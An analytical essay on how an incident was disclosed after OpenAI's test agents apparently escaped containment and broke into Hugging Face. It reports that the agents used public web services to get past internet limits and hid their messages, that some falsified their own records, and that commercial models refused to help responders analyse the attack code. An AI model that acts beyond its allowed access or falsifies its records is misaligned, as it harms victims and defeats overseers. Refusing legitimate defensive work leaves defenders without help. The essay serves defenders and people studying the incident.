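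Capability estimates are the hardest to act on because they don't point to anything to fix. They mainly help a security chief decide what to do first. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, held a panel on 28 July and covered it in *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*. At the panel, Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argued that companies had some time before criminals deliberately directed agents like these. He wanted companies to use it to protect their one to three most important systems. They probably didn't have long, since by November the FBI was warning about the ARTEX attack framework.

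### Hugging Face's technical timeline

Hugging Face published its fullest account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July. Hugo Larcher and his colleagues reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July. They combined the company's logs with records recovered from the outside machine the agents used as a base. The period starts two days before the break-in at Hugging Face because it includes the agents' preparations.

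Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying it released the details "because the technique matters more than the incident". The company's choice of what to include fits that reason. Hugging Face says the interactive replay that accompanies the timeline shows techniques as observed, but with credentials, machine names and indicators removed or disguised.

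Hugging Face was also open about its own mistakes. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several of the company's security tools had detected signs of the intrusion, but the alerts had too low a priority and nobody connected them during the attack. Hugging Face's 16 July notice had given a better impression by crediting the discovery to the company's success in connecting separate signals. Both accounts can be true if the connection came late. Other security teams could learn at least as much from the delay as from Hugging Face's detection method, which the security company Vectra AI called the most transferable part of the incident.

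The timeline is useful even to a team that doesn't expect an attack by an AI agent, because the attack spread mainly through ordinary configuration mistakes. noze turned these mistakes into questions a team could ask about its own systems. Which accounts have administrator rights everywhere, and why? Could a compromised program read the keys that sign other credentials? How much outbound traffic goes to public web services?

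Elastic, which sells security software, went further and matched each stage of the attack to detection rules that its customers could switch on. It said it was not claiming complete coverage. Companies that don't use Elastic could still copy its approach of watching for outcomes, such as a data-processing machine starting programs it has no reason to run.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), published the same day as the timeline, recommended actions for that week, month and quarter. Hugging Face's responders contributed to it, and hundreds of security chiefs reviewed it. Rob T. Lee, a co-author, wrote for the SANS Institute that Hugging Face had rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its staff couldn't tell scattered benchmark code from real malicious software. The first notice had mentioned only rebuilding the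 affected machines. A company planning for such an attack would want to know how much had to be rebuilt, because that affects how long recovery might take.

### Why indicators may help less against agents

Critics attacked Anthropic in 2025 for publishing no indicators with its espionage report. Hugging Face withheld them too, but other defenders probably lost less.

The agents sent commands and stored data through public web services that many companies use for legitimate work, including Hugging Face's own site, instead of setting up their own servers. noze counted more than a hundred single-use addresses on one kind of service alone. Blocking the whole service would disrupt normal work, and blocking an address that the agents had already abandoned would achieve nothing. Elastic also says that an attacker who keeps moving like this rarely leaves a lasting address to look for.

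Indicators can still help a team search its old logs, but an address that the agents used once, against Hugging Face, is unlikely to appear in another organization's logs. The main exception is the operators of the public services, who could have used a list of addresses to find and remove what the agents had left behind.

Some of that material stayed online for more than two months. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, describes more than 80,000 pieces of attack code that a group of outsiders reassembled from a public link-shortening service. Three members of the group worked at Parse, a start-up whose product OpenAI's agents had tried to use in June. Nobody had taken down the links, and some contained Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face told the group that it had revoked the credentials in July, and that it knew the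 agents had used link shorteners but did not know about this list of links.

Patterns of behaviour stay useful for longer, and CISA (2024) had already advised defenders to look for behaviour that doesn't depend on a particular tool. It also advised them to list the network activity they permit instead of trying to list everything they forbid. The advice followed an exercise in which CISA's specialists broke into a US federal organisation and went undetected throughout the first phase.

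Hugging Face's responders noticed signs that they were dealing with an agent. It repeated actions that had already succeeded, and it followed skilful steps with pointless or malformed commands. It also searched for terms connected to its test, though that sign won't help defenders detect an agent run by a criminal. Elastic recommends using such signs as context for other alerts, not as grounds for blocking activity.

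These patterns will also become outdated. Lee said on the SANS panel that the agents were easy to detect because nobody had told them to be stealthy. Joshua Wright, another panellist, added that everything published about the incident becomes training data for future models, so attackers' habits will change faster. He preferred decoys, such as fake credentials that no legitimate user would touch, because they reveal an intruder whatever method it uses.

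### When commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face's responders had too many log entries to read by hand, so they first sent the entries to leading commercial models. The analysis involved submitting large amounts of real attack code, which the providers' safeguards blocked. Hugging Face wrote that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

Hugging Face did not name the models it had tried in its first notice, and Fortune (2026) could report only that one came from a leading US company. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, then told CNBC that the team had tried Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*. noze reports that the timeline also names Claude Opus. Knowing the names allowed other security teams to test those models on their own attack samples before an emergency.

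The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. This also kept the attack data, including stolen credentials, inside the company. The model helped them decode the agents' disguised messages. According to noze, a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the exposed secrets that the decoding revealed. Hugging Face had begun replacing credentials as a precaution, which might have covered some of the rest, but without the decoding it would have had to guess which ones were exposed.

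Some accounts exaggerated the delay. A blogger writing as dyb described an analysis that had "stalled for days" until the open model, GLM-5.2, finished it in hours. Hugging Face did write that its AI agents had done in hours what would usually take days, but it was comparing them with ordinary methods, not with the time it lost to refusals. In its headline, Mint credited the Chinese model with stopping the attack. Jernite did say that the model helped the company contain the attack quickly, but the notice describes GLM-5.2 only as a tool for the forensic analysis.

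People drew different lessons from the refusals. By dyb's account, David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, took them as proof that safeguards handicap American companies. Hugging Face wrote that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. dyb thought the refusals mattered less than the weaknesses that let the agents in and allowed them to spread. dyb is right about the cause of the breach, but a company that fixes those weaknesses will still need to investigate the next breach.

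SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) quotes Randolph Barr, security chief at Cequence Security, who emphasised the asymmetry between an attacker with no restrictions and a victim whose tools refused to work. The article adds that the attacker was unrestricted because OpenAI had deliberately reduced its refusals for a test. The breach therefore doesn't show that criminals can easily get a model of that quality without safeguards, but they can get weaker ones. The security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers advertised them as free of guardrails.

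### Trusted access

Developers' main answer to this problem is trusted access for vetted defenders. OpenAI had added Hugging Face to its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, by the time it announced the breach on 21 July. This access came too late to prevent the refusals, because Hugging Face had already begun its forensic work with open models. OpenAI also had an unusual reason to pay attention to Hugging Face, because OpenAI's own agents had breached it.

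OpenAI encouraged other defenders to apply but did not explain in the post who would qualify or how long approval would take. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos models through Project Glasswing, and each company decides whom to admit to its own programme. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* describes both programmes as controlling access to the companies' most cyber-capable models.

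Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, told SecureWorld that no leading developer offered incident responders a verified way round the safeguards. Her claim seems to overlook OpenAI's programme, which had been advertised two days earlier, but she has a point about emergencies, because a company that has just discovered a break-in can't wait for approval. Approval from one developer also doesn't affect another's safeguards. The models that Hugging Face named were Anthropic's, so membership of OpenAI's programme would not have stopped them from refusing.

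Lee's advice was blunter: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He and Kelley both wanted security teams to keep an open model ready on their own machines. This is sound advice even for a company with trusted access, because using a hosted model still means sending stolen credentials to a third party.

The main objection to trusted access is that the chosen defenders benefit first. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in a statement that OpenAI printed at the end of the post inviting defenders to apply for its restricted programme. Delangue's company makes its money from open models, but small organisations have good reason to share his concern. One reader commented under Hugging Face's notice that the big developers probably wouldn't help anyone outside the Fortune 500, and asked whether a much smaller open model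 would be good enough. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four small AI computers.

Trusted access is easier to justify for finding software flaws than for investigating break-ins. If a vetted company finds a flaw in a widely used product and the maker fixes it, every customer can install the update, as happened with Artifactory. An investigation mostly helps the company that was attacked, so a victim outside the programme gains little from another company's access. Developers could reduce this unfairness by giving access to the forensic firms that smaller victims hire.

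### What defenders did with the information

The strongest argument for disclosure is that it lets defenders prepare for what they now know is possible and prompts other developers to check their own records. Anthropic checked its records two days after OpenAI's announcement and found three break-ins. OpenAI had published very little technical detail by then, but Anthropic needed to know only that a model had got out of a test and attacked a real company. Anthropic's search therefore strongly supports disclosing incidents early and in general terms, but only weakly supports publishing commands and methods.

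Defenders outside the labs needed more detail than Hugging Face's first notice gave. Secure Blink, a security company, had no file signatures or addresses to pass on, and it had to label parts of its analysis as hypotheses, including what kind of credentials the attacker had taken. Elastic could give much more specific advice once the timeline came out.

The timeline also helped people judge the agents' abilities. OpenAI's July post had left out how often its models failed. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Hugging Face, most of the 17,600 actions had failed. This makes the agents look less brilliant and more persistent. Such persistence can help defenders, because each failed attempt is another chance to notice the attacker.

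### Whether the details helped attackers

The timeline contains real commands. Willison praised it, writing that it "doubles as a crash-course in modern adversarial security approaches", but attackers could also learn from it.

Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* reviews the main steps of the attack and concludes that none would have surprised a professional tester in 2015. Wright also found nothing new in the methods. They are right about the methods, but the agents had also found flaws that nobody had reported. Details of those flaws were the most likely to help an attacker, and Hugging Face and OpenAI were both fairly careful with them. Hugging Face fixed its own flaws before describing them in detail. OpenAI waited for JFrog's first fixes before naming Artifactory, and by the time OpenAI published its August report, JFrog had also fixed the flaw that JFrog had missed in July.

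Swarm traces released a dataset of all the code it had decoded, which was far more raw material than either company released. The group removed credentials, personal information and details of Hugging Face's infrastructure, and withheld the names of the link-shortening services. OpenAI's August report had already described how agents combined ordinary web services to get around limits on their internet access, so the group overstated its case when it wrote that none of the details in its report had been public before. Other findings do seem to have been new, including that the agents had searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages.

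The group started investigating about two weeks before it published, but it gave Hugging Face only four days' notice and OpenAI only one day. Four days was enough for Hugging Face to confirm that the credentials no longer worked and to ask for further redactions. A longer wait would have been hard to justify because anyone could already open the links.

### Protecting victims and unreleased models

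Hugging Face had good reason to leave out details of its own systems. A company can replace a stolen password in minutes, but it can't quickly redesign its internal network, so a published description of that network could remain useful to attackers for a long time. Hugging Face gave much the same reason when it asked for details of its infrastructure to be removed from Swarm traces.

However, some of this information was already public. The security company HiddenLayer found two public repositories on Hugging Face where the agents had stored their tools and stolen files, and recovered 510 items. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by HiddenLayer, reports that one file contained 55 sets of internal configuration data. Working credentials were also publicly accessible there during the attack. HiddenLayer reported them to the affected party and did not publish them. Researchers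 who pay for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, could still get the files.

Withholding a detail from a public report protects the victim only if the detail isn't available elsewhere. Here, attackers with a subscription could study the agents' tools, while most defenders had to rely on summaries. HiddenLayer's summary warned that the tools went far beyond what the agents needed to find test answers, and that nothing in the files would have distinguished the tools' makers from an attacker with much wider aims. A security team that finds similar tools therefore shouldn't assume that the intruder has a narrow purpose.

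A developer may also want to avoid revealing what it is building. OpenAI never named the prototype behind most of the attack, but this did defenders very little harm because nobody outside the company could use the model. OpenAI also cut details of the prototype's training from METR's report. A hospital or bank could do nothing with those details, but another AI developer might recognise a training method that it was using itself.

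| What was withheld | Likely or stated reason | Does the reason fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's credentials and machine names | They could help another attacker | Yes |
| Hugging Face's indicators | Presumably the same | Partly; service operators could have used them |
| Artifactory's name, until 28 July | JFrog was still preparing a fix | Yes |
| The prototype's name | The model was unreleased | Yes, and defenders lost little |
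| How OpenAI trained the prototype | Intellectual property | Yes for OpenAI, but other developers lost a possible warning |
| When OpenAI noticed the problem, until August | None given | No security reason is apparent |

Withholding the dates in the last row is the hardest decision to defend, because they would not have exposed a victim, described a model or helped anyone break into a computer. They would mainly have shown that OpenAI noticed the problem after Hugging Face had published its notice.

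### The charge of marketing

A report that a model has broken into a well-defended company also advertises the model. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warned that such disclosures "double as capability marketing" and advised readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until someone corroborated it. Timnit Gebru had made a similar complaint about branding.

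OpenAI's post of 21 July included a chart of recent models' performance in cyber tests, argued that defenders need such models, and invited them to apply for access. All of this may be true and even helpful, but OpenAI had broken into somebody else's systems and could have made the invitation at another time.

Evidence published since then supports the central claim that OpenAI's agents carried out a long and complicated attack. METR read the agents' transcripts, while HiddenLayer and Swarm traces recovered the agents' files without help from either company. Their evidence also includes many details that a company would not choose to advertise, such as the public credentials and the abandoned links. The August report was even less flattering to OpenAI, which admitted in it that its staff had seen warning signs and let a test continue.

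Security companies have commercial motives too. Elastic's analysis recommends Elastic's rules, and HiddenLayer paid for its article. Readers should allow for this, but they can check a detection rule or a recovered file themselves, which they couldn't do with OpenAI's description of its test environment as "highly isolated".

Other critics thought the disclosures shifted blame to the machine. Ciaran Martin, formerly of the National Cyber Security Centre, told the SANS panel that the model had done what it was told and had not gone rogue. He considered the breach a failure of testing and containment, because the model should not have been able to do what it did. Sophos, another security company, also called the breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story". Dana Simberkoff, the chief risk officer at AvePoint, told SecureWorld that a company can't defend itself by saying it never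 intended the model to go where it did.

These critics are right about who was responsible, but Martin's account of the model is too simple. METR later reported that each agent had instructions to use one specific flaw, and that some agents had falsified their own records. An account of the containment alone would have left out behaviour that other developers needed to know about. OpenAI's August report, which has separate chapters on the lessons for security and for the models' training, is fairer than the July post, which emphasised "hyperfocused" models.

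Schneier asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the breach to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that escaped onto the early internet and led to its author's conviction. He suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Delangue had taken a milder view in July, writing that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

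One of Schneier's readers replied that prosecutors had proved intent in the Morris case, whereas OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. The best public evidence on that point is OpenAI's account of the decision on 27 June to let the test continue.
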